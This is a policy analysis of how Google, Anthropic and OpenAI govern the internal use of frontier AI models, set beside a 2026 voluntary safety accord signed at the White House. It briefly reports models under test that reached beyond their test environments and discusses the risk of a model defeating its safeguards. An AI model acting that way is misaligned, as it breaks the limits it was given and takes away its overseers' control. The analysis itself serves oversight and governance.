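On September 29, 2026, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai signed a safety accord with President Trump and the leaders of five other technology companies. Google had committed to its own rule a year earlier, and the accord came too late to influence version 3.0 or 3.1.

Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An internal team should check that these controls work, an independent outsider should also assess them, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports.

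None of the four layers, as reported, mentions internal use. The first still partly applies to it, because it covers training and asks companies to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which can happen as easily inside a company as outside. The incidents that Mascellino (2026) connects to this wording in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* support that reading, because they involved models under test at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that reached beyond their test environments.

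The outside assessor and the board committee would fill two of the largest gaps in Google's rule. But the accord sets no deadline for a review before employees start using a model, and nobody can enforce it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote the signatories as accepting that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

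### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

Anthropic relies heavily on published risk reports, which assess the danger from its models, including from internal use. The reports follow the pattern of its 2025 pilot sabotage report. A model can meet the company's threshold for AI research even if Anthropic only expects it to accelerate that research.

Anthropic has tried short checks before wider internal use, such as the 24-hour review of its Mythos model. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning research that makes AI more powerful.

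The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats AI self-improvement as one of its main risk categories and sets two levels for it. A model reaches "High" if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can carry out AI research fully automatically. One sign of this would be developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI applies the framework to models it plans to release and to significant agents that only its staff use.

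| | Google (version 3.1) | Anthropic | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High-risk internal use of a model at an ML R&D CCL | For the 14-day wait, every new frontier model | A model at the High or Critical level for self-improvement |
| Moment of review | Before the high-risk use begins | Risk reports at intervals; the wait comes before capabilities research | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development at Critical |
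| Reviewer | An unnamed governance function | Anthropic's staff; METR has reviewed several reports | The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises OpenAI's leaders |
| What is published | No duty to publish the safety case or the decision | Risk reports, with some passages removed | Test results and reasoning for major deployments |

### Where Google's rule is stricter, and where it is looser

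Google's rule requires more before internal use than Anthropic's 14-day wait does. Under Google's rule, someone must write a safety case, and the governance function must find it adequate. Anthropic's wait sets no standard that must be met, and it is too short for a thorough safety case, given that the pilot sabotage report took about six months. The wait also applies only to capabilities research, so by its terms a new model could start writing Anthropic's security software on the first day. Google's rule would cover that use if the model had reached an ML R&D CCL.

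Google's rule is also stricter than OpenAI's at the first level. OpenAI's specific safeguard for a model rated High in self-improvement is tighter security, which protects against theft. Google's safety case has to address misalignment as well, including the possibility that the model defeats the safeguards.

Google's trigger is looser than Anthropic's. Anthropic's two-week wait applies to every new frontier model, so nobody has to establish first that the model has sped up research. This avoids the circularity problem in acceleration level 1. A team also can't avoid the wait by describing its deployment as low-risk. The wait could catch an obvious problem in the first model to reach level 1, which Google's rule might miss.

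OpenAI's framework is stricter than Google's about training. When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, whereas Google exempts further development from deployment review even for a model that can replace any of its research teams. OpenAI also names the group that reviews the evidence, so outsiders know whom to ask about a decision, though the group isn't independent because it advises the same leaders who want to use the model.

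Google's rule is loosest on publication. Anthropic has let METR examine its risk reports and publish criticism, which readers can compare with Anthropic's own argument. Google could approve a weak safety case for internal use, and outsiders would learn of it only if Google included it in a confidential summary to California or an employee reported it.
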